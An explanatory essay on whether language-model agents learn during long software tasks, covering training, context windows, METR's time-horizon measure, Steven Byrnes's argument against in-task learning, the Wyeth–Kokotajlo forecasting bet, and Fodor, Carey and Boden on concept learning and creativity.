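# Do language models learn during long tasks, or only recombine what they already know?

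## How language models are trained, run and set to long tasks

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible continuation is. It writes by picking a continuation, adding it to the passage and repeating the process. Programmers now also use these models as agents, which open files, run programs and correct their own mistakes for long stretches without human intervention. Some agents finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a full working day. Some researchers think the model only rearranges what it absorbed in training during such a job, while others think it learns about an unfamiliar project much as a new employee would. The answer depends on which parts of the system change during the work.

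### Training

A model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed list. A common word is often a single token, and a rare word or an odd variable name splits into several. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. The weights determine what it computes from a sequence of tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a recent Chinese model, describes a main network with 552 billion weights and a separate component, Engram, with another 196 billion. The model uses only a small part of these at a time, about 8 billion for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes.

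The weights start out as random numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and code, and at each position the model assigns every token on its list a probability of coming next. The penalty, called the "loss", is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.7 if p was one half and about 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this a very large number of times. Whatever helps to predict the next token can end up in the weights, including grammar, history and Python, which nobody enters by hand. A programmer's knowledge, for example, helps a great deal in predicting the next line of a program.

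Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Developers then train it further to make it better at completing tasks, and for agents the most important method is reinforcement learning (RL). The model tries a task many times, a grader scores each attempt (for example, by checking whether code passes its tests), and the training algorithm changes the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. RL is easiest to apply when a machine can check the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, credits RL with driving gains in coding and mathematics, and notes that it is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to show.

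In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of pretraining alone, the perplexity of its models before any further training. Perplexity expresses a model's average loss as a number of options, so a model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the figure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to models that reason at length. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The inference is plausible, but it depends on a measurement that is easily distorted, since OpenAI had little unseen text to test on and a change in how a model splits text into tokens shifts the score.

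### What changes while a model runs

Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed. Everyone who uses a given version of a model uses the same weights, and a long day's work on someone's code does not change them.

The text does change as the model works. The model produces each token by one forward pass, a single run through its layers that ends in a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token and appends it to the text, and the next pass begins. The text that the model can read at one time is its context window, which has to hold the instructions, files, tool results and the model's own earlier output. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex Agent Loop*, an account of the company's coding agent, defines the window as the maximum number of tokens for one call to the model, counting both input and output. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with a window of a million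 tokens, enough for several long novels.

Processing all of that again for every new token would waste computation. In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. To process a later token, it compares a third list, that token's query, with the keys of the earlier tokens and mixes their values in proportion to how well they match. This operation, called attention, is how information moves from one place in the text to another. Since a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, the system can compute them once and store them in the KV cache. *Inside the Codex Agent Loop* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's servers reuse this cache from one step of an agent's work to the next, so that they only need to process the newest text.

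Anyone who has the model's weights and the text can rebuild the KV cache from scratch. The cache holds the text in a processed form and contains no facts from anywhere else. Whether processing a text in this way could itself amount to learning is a harder question, and part of the dispute.

The last changing part is the chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes and then reads before it answers or acts. A single forward pass can perform only a limited number of sequential computation steps, but writing down an intermediate result lets the next pass start from it. The chain of thought occupies the context window like any other text, so the model can still use a conclusion it wrote an hour ago if that text remains in the window.

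### One small task, step by step

An agent is a model together with a scaffold, which is an ordinary program. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the scaffold as giving the model tools and managing the loop of interaction. (METR is a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do.) In Codex, according to InfoQ (2026), the model requests a tool in its output. The scaffold runs the tool, collects the result, and adds the request and any reasoning to the end of the prompt, which the model then reads again. The loop repeats until the model produces a final message for the user.

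*Prompt Caching in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) lists what is in the context window before the first step. In order, the list includes the system instructions, the tool definitions, AGENTS.md (a file of standing notes about the project) and finally the user's request. Suppose the user asks the model to find and fix a fault that makes invoices in a small web shop come out ten times too high.

1. **Read a file.** The model writes a command to open the invoice code, and the scaffold appends the file's text to the prompt. The code divides a stored price by 100 to get dollars. That fact is new, and it is in the context window (and, once the model has processed it, in the KV cache). The ability to read the code at all, and to recognise a division by 100 as the usual way from cents to dollars, comes from the weights.

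2. **Run a test, see an error.** The test takes a stored price of 12500, expects 12.50 and gets 125.00. The scaffold appends this output too. Again the new information is in the context window.

3. **Work out the cause.** The model writes that this shop must store prices in tenths of a cent. Neither the file nor the error message states this. It follows from the two together, and it now exists as a sentence in the chain of thought, which is to say in the context window.

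4. **Edit.** The model issues a change from 100 to 1000 and runs the test again, which passes. The correction is now in two places, in the file on disk and in the record of the edit in the window.

5. **Write a note.** The model adds a line to AGENTS.md saying that prices are in tenths of a cent. When the session ends, the window and the cache go. The note stays on disk, and the next session will have it in the window from the start.

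The model's weights never changed. Vaughan (2026) reports in *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* that Codex resends the full history to the model at every iteration, because each request is independent of earlier ones. If someone stopped the work after step 3 and sent the same text to another copy of the model on another machine, that copy would continue the job from there.

On long tasks, the context window eventually fills up. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* explains that Codex then replaces the full history with a smaller version, part of which is an encrypted record of the model's internal state. An agent may therefore carry forward information that a person can't read. If a detail is neither in the shortened history nor saved on disk, the agent has to find it again.

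### Measuring how long a task an agent can manage

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the usual yardstick for long tasks. Skilled professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, first attempted the tasks against the clock. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. The shortest tasks take seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a trading simulation run up to thirty times faster on a graphics processor while keeping everything working.

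Then AI agents attempt the same tasks several times each, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure. For each agent METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are two numbers chosen to fit that agent's results. If t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an imaginary agent with h at two hours and β at 1, using natural logarithms, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real agents, whose 80% horizons were four to six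 times shorter than their 50% horizons. With only two numbers to adjust, though, the curve is inflexible, and METR (2026) acknowledged in a January note that improving on very hard tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon.

An eight-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the agent runs. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. METR does not count a series of separate short tasks as a long one, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its example of a real multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. People cite this measure in arguments about learning because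 a task that is long in METR's sense tends to depend on things one finds out along the way.

The human times also come from people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix issues in METR's code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. An "eight-hour task" may therefore take about an hour for someone who knows the code.

Single time horizon values deserve some caution. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that people typically attempted each of the 228 tasks in the current suite about four times, and that METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks. Their reanalysis also finds that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. ErnestScribbler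 (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times as large as the variation between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every variant of that analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon value.

The suite has too few long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. METR (2026) counted no task over 30 hours in March, and in May, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. A November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. Results also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents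 succeeded only 35% of the time on the company's own four-to-eight-hour research tasks.

The reasons models became able to complete longer tasks bear on whether they learn during them. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents seemed to be held back more by difficulty stringing actions together than by a lack of skill or knowledge for any single step. Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-4 had repeated actions that had already failed in 12 of 31 failed runs, against 2 of 32 for o1, a later OpenAI model, though the samples are small and o1 was failing at harder tasks. The later model made better use of the results of its earlier actions. The counts fit both a better-trained habit of reading its own record and the beginnings of learning on the job.

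The agent working on the web shop could not have written correct price code for that shop at the start of the session, except by luck, but by the end it could. Because of the note, it can do so in the next session too. Its weights have not changed, and everything it gained is in a few lines of text. A person who gained the same ability in an afternoon would say they had learned how the shop stores its prices. When an agent ends a task able to do something it could not do at the start, has it learned, or has it only combined what it already had with some facts it was shown?

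## The argument that eight-hour software work needs no new learning

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about how brains learn, thinks nobody should call eight-hour software work learning. He said so in March 2026, in the comments under his essay "You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn". The essay is about whether a model with fixed weights can copy the way another system improves, and software came up only as a side issue.

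### The exchange

Byrnes starts from a program that learns to play the Atari game Breakout by trial and error. It begins with random moves and, over a million rounds, changes its own weights until it plays well. Suppose someone trains a network of the kind used for language models to predict every move the program makes as it learns, then freezes the network's weights. Byrnes says this imitator would not go on improving for another ten million moves until it far surpassed the play in its training data. In his view, the only practical way to find out where millions of steps of learning lead is to carry them out and let the weights change.

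Byrnes thinks the same holds for people. A model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. But it can't imitate how Joe changes during that month, at least not in a way that would carry over to a person who spends years building a new field. Byrnes calls this kind of change "real" continual learning, in which each gain builds on earlier ones and the total can grow very large. One of his examples is a 15-year-old who becomes a world expert in something twenty years later.

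A commenter worried that this argument would rule out too much. Ten years earlier, the commenter wrote, someone could have used it to show that no such network would ever match a human expert over eight hours of software work. That work involves some learning, because the programmer has to find their way around a new codebase and check code against unfamiliar tests. The commenter called this learning shallow, since it hardly changes the programmer's picture of the world, but still counted it as learning. Models now do eight-hour tasks, so the commenter asked Byrnes to explain why Joe's deeper kind of learning is so much harder to imitate than the shallow kind.

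Byrnes gave two answers. The first was that the commenter had left out the millions of steps, and a lot can happen over millions of steps when each depends on the last. The second was that the eight-hour work involves no learning. He granted that an ordinary human would learn while doing it, but he believes a person who had read 2 billion lines of code could do METR's eight-hour tasks without learning anything new.

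Byrnes's answer about scale would have been enough to defend the essay. In it, he allows that future models might reproduce what a group of brilliant people could do in one minute, since a minute gives people little chance to learn, but he denies that models could reproduce what the same people could do in 100 years. Eight hours is much closer to a minute, so he could have accepted that eight-hour software work involves a little shallow learning and that models with fixed weights can handle it. Instead he made the stronger claim that the work needs no new learning, and that is the claim that bears on whether agents learn on the job.

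### A hundred years of reading code

The 2 billion lines are Byrnes's figure for the code from GitHub, the main public site for sharing programs, in a well-known collection of training text called the Pile. He thinks current models have probably seen far more. He equates the figure with reading code 24 hours a day for 100 years, which works out to about 1.6 seconds per line. At that speed, someone who read code for 2,000 hours a year over a 40-year career would get through about 180 million lines, so reading all 2 billion would take about eleven careers. Real programmers also spend much of their careers doing things other than reading.

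Byrnes needs only a couple of sentences for the argument. Written out in full, it has more steps than that:

1. A language model's training data include at least 2 billion lines of code.
2. A person who had read that much would already have every concept and technique that METR's eight-hour tasks call for.
3. The tasks demand nothing more than putting those concepts and techniques together in new ways.
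4. Putting together what one already knows is not learning.
5. So this person could do the tasks without learning.
6. A model is in the same position as this person, so it could do them without learning too.

This is a conclusion about what is possible. If it is right, a model's success on these tasks doesn't show whether the model learned anything during them. Someone who correctly says that 17 times 23 is 391 may have remembered the answer or worked it out. Byrnes goes further than the thought experiment supports when he says that the work should not count as learning at all.

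### New scenes from old parts

Byrnes argues that putting known things together is not learning. As an example, he describes a football stadium full of bunnies, with a fuzzy pink microphone dropping into it from a helicopter. Almost certainly nobody had seen or described this scene before he did, yet readers picture it immediately and can answer questions about it, such as what the nearest bunnies will do. They can do this because they already knew about microphones, helicopters and bunnies, and how things fall.

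If a person can think of a hundred options for each of six parts of such a scene (the colour, texture, object, vehicle, venue and animal), there are 100⁶, or a trillion, possible scenes. Going through them at one a second would take more than 30,000 years. One popular argument that models learn is that an agent has written a program that appears nowhere in its training data. The example refutes this argument, because nearly every program of any length is new in that sense.

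Masley makes a very similar point in *AI can obviously create new knowledge*, though he is defending AI and Byrnes is stressing its limits. He takes two facts that anyone can look up, the cost of renovating Union Station and the price of avocado toast. Combining them gives a true belief that probably nobody had held before. This kind of new knowledge is easy to make, with or without AI. Masley suspects that people who deny that AI can produce new knowledge really mean new concepts. He is much more cautious about those, and finds it hard to imagine a model of the present kind inventing negative numbers on its own. He and Byrnes can therefore agree about what models do while disagreeing about how impressive it is.

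The microphone example is less helpful for understanding a day's programming, because the sentence describing it gives the whole scene at once, including the microphone's color. In the web shop, the agent had to open a file and run a test before it could work out how the shop stored its prices, and a long job contains many discoveries like this. Every one of them may still be an arrangement of familiar parts, but someone would have to check that by studying software work.

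### Whether reading is enough

Byrnes doesn't believe that having access to text is the same as understanding it. In the same discussion he imagines Grog, a man from 30,000 BC, who is given a database containing the knowledge of 1,000 textbooks and asked to invent a cheaper lidar (a device that measures distance with laser light). Grog can look up any fact about pulsed lasers, but he would need years of study before he could use any of it. Elsewhere Byrnes remarks that owning a library of unread mathematics books doesn't make someone a mathematician.

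His argument therefore depends on pretraining giving a model real understanding of code, which he thinks it does. This view has some merit, because a model in pretraining guesses every token in turn, which is closer to working through 2 billion lines of exercises with the answers supplied than to just reading them.

But reading alone, even reading this demanding, did not produce agents that could do eight-hour tasks. By OpenAI's perplexity figures, pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while time horizons went from minutes to hours. GPT-4 had read an immense amount of code, but it still kept repeating actions that had just failed. The later models had far more practice, through reinforcement learning. A person who had read code for a hundred years but never run a program might be in much the same position as GPT-4. Published code is mostly finished and shows few of the false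 starts that went into it.

Byrnes can easily fix this. All the practice took place before the task began, so he can add a few decades of exercises to his imagined reader's century of reading and say that this person would have nothing left to learn. But that practice might also teach the reader how to learn during a task, such as how to explore an unfamiliar codebase, notice a wrong guess and act differently afterwards. Another commenter under the essay made roughly this point, arguing that longer training tasks put more pressure on a model to learn things within a single attempt. The well-practised reader may then be very good at learning quickly, and may use that skill to do the eight-hour tasks.

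The story also has a problem because its reader is human. A human's brain keeps changing during the work, whether or not the work requires it, and it is hard to imagine someone whose brain doesn't. A model is more like a reader who finished the hundred years, then lost the ability to form new memories and had to work from notes, rereading them every few seconds. Could this person finish an eight-hour job?

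Plausibly they could, as long as every note used only ideas they already had. They would understand "Prices are in tenths of a cent" each time they read it. But if a note relied on a concept they had first met that morning, they would have to grasp the concept from scratch at every reading. Byrnes expects models to fail in this situation, for example when a model has to understand linear algebra from a textbook in its context window. His claim about software thus amounts to saying that in eight hours of METR's kind of work, an agent never needs to write itself a note that it could not understand immediately.

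### What nobody could have read

Someone can read any amount of code and still not know how a particular shop stores its prices. ezyang (2026), a programmer writing about what coding agents need to be told, observes that someone has to gather this kind of context again for every new project. Some of it isn't in the code, and an agent might have to talk to people to get it. He contrasts this with a model that could learn continually, which could join a team like a new developer and build up its understanding by reading, talking and doing projects.

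Knowing a particular codebase saves a lot of time. METR's outside contractors could program, but they were much slower than its regular maintainers, and much of the difference presumably came from what the maintainers knew about that code. The reader of 2 billion lines would start in the contractors' position. They might work extremely quickly, but they would still have to find out facts about the code, and if finding out a fact is learning, they would learn something new.

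Byrnes distinguishes knowledge, meaning new ways of thinking about and dealing with the world, from information, meaning keeping track of what is going on. He complains that people who discuss continual learning in language models worry about models losing track of information, when the real problem is that models fail to build new knowledge. He would therefore say that the agent in the web shop collects information all day but doesn't learn.

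This brings Byrnes much closer to the commenter than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both accept that the agent finds things out, and both think its general picture of the world hardly changes. The commenter calls this shallow learning, while Byrnes won't call it learning. If that were their only disagreement, they could settle it by agreeing on terms.

A maintainer who knows a codebase well has a working model of it, which is something between a single fact and a new concept. They know which parts depend on which, why an ugly workaround is there, and what will break if someone removes it. The model consists of ordinary facts, but it lets the maintainer predict things not stated in any of them. Byrnes expects language models to do badly in odd private codebases with many interrelated complexities that appear nowhere on the internet, so he does think some software work requires the kind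 of learning he has in mind. His reader of 2 billion lines is meant to handle METR's tasks, and the argument shouldn't be extended to software work in general.

METR's tasks are also unusually easy for a newcomer to take on. METR acknowledges that every task in its suite is self-contained and that none involves an extended exchange with a person, whereas most human projects that take months require collaboration. An agent never has to ask a colleague why a billing system was built a certain way, for example. A critic of the suite has pointed out that an agent could attempt one of its hour-long tasks, working out a data format from examples, by loading all the examples into its context window at once. Fixing a bug in a large existing project may also take an hour for someone who knows the project, but that person relies on months of earlier experience with it.

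### Learning for whom?

Byrnes remarks that the work would be learning for an ordinary human. An ordinary programmer and the hundred-year reader could both take the same eight-hour task, go through the same steps and end up knowing the same things about the code. He says that only the programmer would have learned, so the difference must lie in what each of them knew at the start.

That is reasonable, but it suggests that the amount of learning a task needs depends on who is doing it, not that the task needs none. A Portuguese speaker can read much of a Spanish newspaper without lessons, while a Japanese speaker may need years of them, but this doesn't mean that reading Spanish requires no learning. Prior knowledge also often speeds up learning rather than replacing it, which is why an experienced programmer picks up a new codebase faster than a beginner does. The thought experiment increases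 the reader's prior knowledge until "learns very quickly" begins to sound like "has nothing to learn", without specifying where one becomes the other.

The time horizon is hard to use as evidence for either side because METR defines task lengths by the working times of people, none of whom has read 2 billion lines of code. A programmer might spend six of the eight hours learning an unfamiliar library that the model already knew thoroughly. Two tasks of equal length could therefore require very different amounts of learning from the model, and the time horizon would not show the difference.

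### Wyeth's prediction

A year before Byrnes's essay, another sceptic, the AI researcher Cole Wyeth, had based a forecast on the opposite assumption about what long tasks require. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Wyeth doubted that language models were on course for this, and offered to bet $100 that AI agents would not have replaced human AI engineers by 2027. He would pay $50 if the outcome was hard to judge.

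Kokotajlo wanted a disagreement that would resolve sooner, so he asked whether METR's time horizons would have levelled off or grown at least fourfold a year later. Wyeth expected them to level off. But he found it hard to picture a four-hour software task that could not be done in one hour, so he was more confident that they would not grow sixteenfold in two years. The best models then managed tasks of about an hour, so fourfold and sixteenfold growth would mean horizons of roughly 4 and 16 hours. Kokotajlo said he would expect advanced AI later if the horizons faltered, and Wyeth said he would become very worried that it was near if they kept growing.

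Later in 2025 Wyeth predicted more specifically that progress would stall at tasks between 4 and 16 hours long, because these would require an AI to develop a sophisticated model of the problem. Another sceptic of language models disagreed, and would happily have bet against him on METR's benchmark. This person thought Wyeth was relying on intuitions about when a *human* would need a new model, and that a language model may be able to retrieve a stored template of the solution where a human has to build a model of the problem.

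The writer acknowledged that little is known about the limits of this trick. It might stop working on tasks of a week, a month or more than a year, or it might never stop. The writer guessed that the limit was under a month, mainly because data and computing power would run out before templates could get any bigger. If models did reach a year, they would in a sense still only be solving problems that people had already solved, but they could solve anything between those problems, which the writer admitted would be very strange. The writer was about 80% confident in this general view.

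Wyeth objected that if the template idea were right, models would already be useful for software engineering and able to produce changes that a project's owners would accept. METR had recently tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early that year, on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR's reviewers looked at four of the changes that passed the automatic tests, and none was good enough to accept as it stood. Others in the discussion replied that four is a very small number and that they had themselves seen agents write acceptable code. The result was weak evidence against templates in any case, because a stored template could easily produce working code that no maintainer would want.

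### How the bet stands

A prediction market on the wager favoured Kokotajlo fairly early, and Wyeth pointed out that shares in his victory were cheap. By December 2025, Wyeth was writing that he might lose. He had come to trust straight-line extrapolations of METR's trend in the short to medium term because they kept being right. He described himself as often confused about language models and only weakly attached to his views.

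In a planning exercise of March 2026, METR (2026) took the horizon of the models available that February to be about 12 hours. Wyeth was therefore wrong about the fourfold mark, which was reached before its deadline. The deadline for the sixteenfold mark was the spring of 2027, but that mark is beyond the range in which METR trusts its own measurements, so results from the suite the two men argued about can't clearly settle the question. The $100 bet about engineers looks much better for Wyeth. AI companies still employ many engineers, and in October OpenAI's agents were still failing at most of the company's own longer research tasks.

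*AI 2027* also got some forecasts wrong. It predicted that agents would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests them on real bugs in open-source software, but according to Wyeth the best score was still around 81% in December. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo felt that progress had been somewhat, but not dramatically, slower than in the scenario.

Wyeth returned to the subject in a comment on Byrnes's essay. He still tended to agree that learning from the context window, without changing the weights, will not be enough, and called himself one of the most prolific advocates of that view. But he said that drawing the obvious conclusions from it had made his predictions worse overall. He now leaned towards betting that fairly small modifications, such as occasionally training models on their own reasoning, would give them continual learning.

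So Wyeth kept most of the theory but lost confidence in what followed from it. The forecast rested on two beliefs: that a model with fixed weights cannot build a new model of a problem while it works, and that tasks of 4 to 16 hours require one. If both were true, horizons should have stalled. They did not, so at least one belief is false, but the result doesn't identify which. Byrnes and the defender of templates conclude that the tasks never required a new model. The commenter under Byrnes's essay concludes that the agents do manage some learning. Both sides accept METR's numbers, and a horizon of 50 or 100 hours would not change either conclusion.

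### What each side would count against itself

The template view is the hardest to refute. Its defender accepted that using templates might work for tasks of any length, so no time horizon could disprove the view. When another participant asked what models were *not* getting better at fast enough, the defender named scientific innovation. The defender expected models to improve at that too, but to lag well behind their other abilities until the resources for scaling ran out. A series of real scientific innovations from language models would therefore count against the view, although people would have to agree on which innovations were real.

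Byrnes makes a riskier prediction. He says, without hedging, that a model trained on nothing to do with linear algebra could not extend the subject from textbooks in its context window. If a model did so, it would be strong evidence against his view. In software, the equivalent would be an agent that does well in a large private codebase built around its own ideas. But after any such success, someone could re-examine the codebase and decide that its ideas had been familiar to the model all along. The prediction is therefore testable only if someone records which ideas are new to the model before the agent starts work.

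One of Byrnes's main opponents in the discussion granted that current models are bad at continual learning and would fail the linear-algebra test, and argued only that further scaling might plausibly fix this. Someone who defends model learning on these grounds can attribute any failure by a current model to its size. The more modest claim, that agents already do some shallow learning in a codebase, is easier to test. Suppose a codebase consistently breaks common conventions, with prices in tenths of a cent and lists indexed from seven. An agent that learns should make mistakes early on and fewer as the day goes by, while one that only retrieves templates should keep wrongly applying the usual conventions. METR's scoring program would not distinguish these agents if both passed the final tests, because it scores only the finished work.

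## Where recombination ends and learning begins

Suppose a wholesaler has a large private codebase with its own query language for stock, and a programmer and an AI agent each get a day to write reports in that language. Most of it is ordinary database work under unfamiliar names, but the keyword "known" is unusual. The query "stock on 1 March known 5 March" returns the stock on 1 March according to what the company had recorded by 5 March. Say an empty warehouse received 40 crates on 1 March, a clerk entered 400 by mistake, and someone corrected the figure on 8 March. The query returns 400, but with "known 10 March" it returns 40. An auditor who wants to know why nobody reordered needs the mistaken figure, because it was the one on record at the time.

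The programmer has only ever used databases with one date per record. In the morning they mistake "known" for a filter that drops recent entries, and their reports come out wrong. By the afternoon they think of every record as having two dates, one for when something was true and one for when the company found out. The agent also gets its first few queries wrong. Then it writes in its notes that the data are "bitemporal", a term in its pretraining data that database specialists use for this arrangement. By the evening both write correct queries.

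### Learning a concept one cannot yet express

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody ever learns a new concept, which would mean that the programmer didn't either. He first made the case in *The Language of Thought* (1975), and he summarised it thirty years later at a symposium, of which Niyogi and Snedeker's *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005) is the transcript:

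1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis and confirm it by experience.
2. Nobody can learn a primitive concept (one with no simpler parts) in this way, because stating the hypothesis already requires the concept.
3. Most concepts are primitive.

It follows that people don't learn most of their concepts. Under the 1975 argument, people can still build complex concepts out of primitive ones, so the only concept learning left is recombination. If the programmer's idea of two dates is a complex concept made of "record", "date" and "find out", they could have learned it by combining them.

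Fodor later decided that he didn't need the third step, which had attracted most of the objections. The revised argument, which he also gave in *LOT 2* (2008), rules out learning complex concepts as well. His example is "bachelor". To learn that a bachelor is an unmarried man, a person has to think about being an unmarried man, and anyone who can think about that already has the concept. Similarly, the programmer can't test the guess that "known 5 March" means "according to records entered by 5 March" without being able to think about records entered by a certain date. On Fodor's view, the programmer already had the concept and found out which word the company uses for it.

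Fodor allowed that people might acquire a concept such as stock records after birth by some process that isn't learning, much as a gosling imprints on its mother. In *Learning Matters*, Margolis and Laurence (2011) say he attributes concept acquisition to purely biological processes, and argue that he fails to show that learning can't explain it.

The blog post *fodor on concepts* (2013) explains the core of the argument without the technicalities. A theory of learning describes how a learner should move among hypotheses as data come in, so it assumes those hypotheses are already available. Byrnes makes a similar point about language models. A commenter asked whether reading the context window might approximate Bayesian inference, in which a learner shifts belief among hypotheses as evidence arrives. Byrnes replied that such inference can only do as well as its space of hypotheses allows,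 and that the right hypothesis lies far outside the space of a model with fixed weights.

Fodor's argument also applies to brains, though Byrnes thinks people escape this limit because their brains change. The possible settings of a brain's connections, or of a network's weights, also form a fixed space, though an immensely larger one, and training searches it. If the argument is sound, it applies to both the programmer and the agent, so it can't show that only one of them learned.

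Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, thinks Fodor's argument has a gap. Fodor assumes that anyone who thinks a thought already had the ability to think it. Deigan's counterexample is a terrible golfer who gets a hole-in-one thanks to a tree and a gust of wind, despite lacking the ability to get one. Many cognitive scientists believe people test hypotheses by random sampling, generating candidates partly by chance and mostly keeping the ones that fit the evidence. A learner could then stumble on a hypothesis they couldn't have produced at will, confirm it, and possess the concept only afterwards.

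The lucky hypothesis may well consist of familiar parts. If so, the learner has both recombined what they had and learned something, and Byrnes is wrong to treat recombination as ruling out learning. Language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so an agent could get lucky in the same way, as long as something preserves the result.

Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, denies that a learner must be able to state the hypothesis at the start. *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011), her summary of her 2009 book, uses children's number words as a main example. Infants can track up to three or four separate objects and roughly compare larger amounts, but not precisely enough to tell 10 from 11. The grammar they later learn distinguishes one thing from several, but none of these abilities lets them represent exactly ten.

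American middle-class children can recite the number words in order soon after their second birthday. At that point, according to Carey, "one, two, three, four" means no more to them than "a, b, c, d". They work out what "one" means, then seven to nine months later "two", then "three" and "four", and they treat every higher number word as roughly "some". They understand how counting works a year and a half to two years after learning the list. They get there by noticing a parallel between two orders they already know, in which the next word in the list goes with a set that has one more thing in it. They then guess that this holds all the way up the list.

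Carey calls the process bootstrapping. The learner first acquires symbols as placeholders, defined only by how they relate to one another, and then gives them fuller meaning through analogy and experiment. The programmer might likewise type "known today" at the end of every query because all the existing queries have it, and only later work out what it does.

One obvious objection is that bootstrapping also presupposes the concept, because a child who guesses that each word means one more than the last must already be able to think "one more". Carey answers that infants can match two sets item by item, and this procedure is sensitive to an extra item, but they have no symbol for the difference that they could use in a thought. Bootstrapping provides that symbol. She agrees that the content has to come from somewhere, and even attributes the new system's power to combining several older ones,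 but she denies that the child defines "seven" using symbols an infant has.

This hasn't ended the argument. In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping* (2011), Carey answers commentators who doubted the jump itself or her explanation of it, and in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014) she defends the same theses against the philosopher Georges Rey. Carey and her critics disagree about whether a mind has a concept when it only has a procedure that implicitly uses it. If it does, Fodor can say that children only gain better access to a concept they already had. Carey's evidence that something substantial changes is that children either pass all the tests of counting or fail all of them. Fodor could call that change "access", but most people would still call it learning.

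These changes are also slow, which is more important for a day of programming. Carey reports that half of the college-bound students who take the SAT don't understand fractions and decimals, and that Kepler took years to develop his idea that a force from the sun moves the planets. If only changes of this size count as learning, human programmers hardly ever learn anything in eight hours either.

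### Combining ideas and changing the space

Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, drew a distinction that fits Byrnes's examples better. She was mainly interested in human creativity, as she explains in *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004), but she used computers to study it. *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) gives her three kinds:

- **Combinational** creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Byrnes's fuzzy pink microphone belongs here. The Marginalian (2026) quotes Boden's condition that a truly novel combination needs "a rich store of knowledge", which language models certainly have.
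- **Exploratory** creativity finds new possibilities within a conceptual space, Boden's term for a structured style of thought such as a school of painting or a theory of nature.
- **Transformational** creativity changes the space itself, so that someone can think what they could not have thought before. In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, Boden describes these as the deepest cases.

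In the wholesaler's language, writing a report from documented keywords is combination. Exploration would be noticing that you can run the same query with two different "known" dates and subtract the results to find every correction made in between, even though nobody at the company had tried it. Adding a third kind of date, for when the company told its customers, and working out how it interacts with the other two would change the space, because people could then write queries that the language previously couldn't express.

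Byrnes would presumably accept that models can combine and explore, but reserve transformation for real learners. But it's hard to say where exploration ends and transformation begins, because that depends on how one describes the space. The wholesaler's staff would see the third date as a change to their query language, while someone who thinks of query languages as having any number of dates would see it as one more. An agent that has read about hundreds of query languages may therefore be exploring when it does something that looks transformational to the staff. Boden claimed that AI can model all three kinds of creativity, so she didn't intend any of them as something machines couldn't do.

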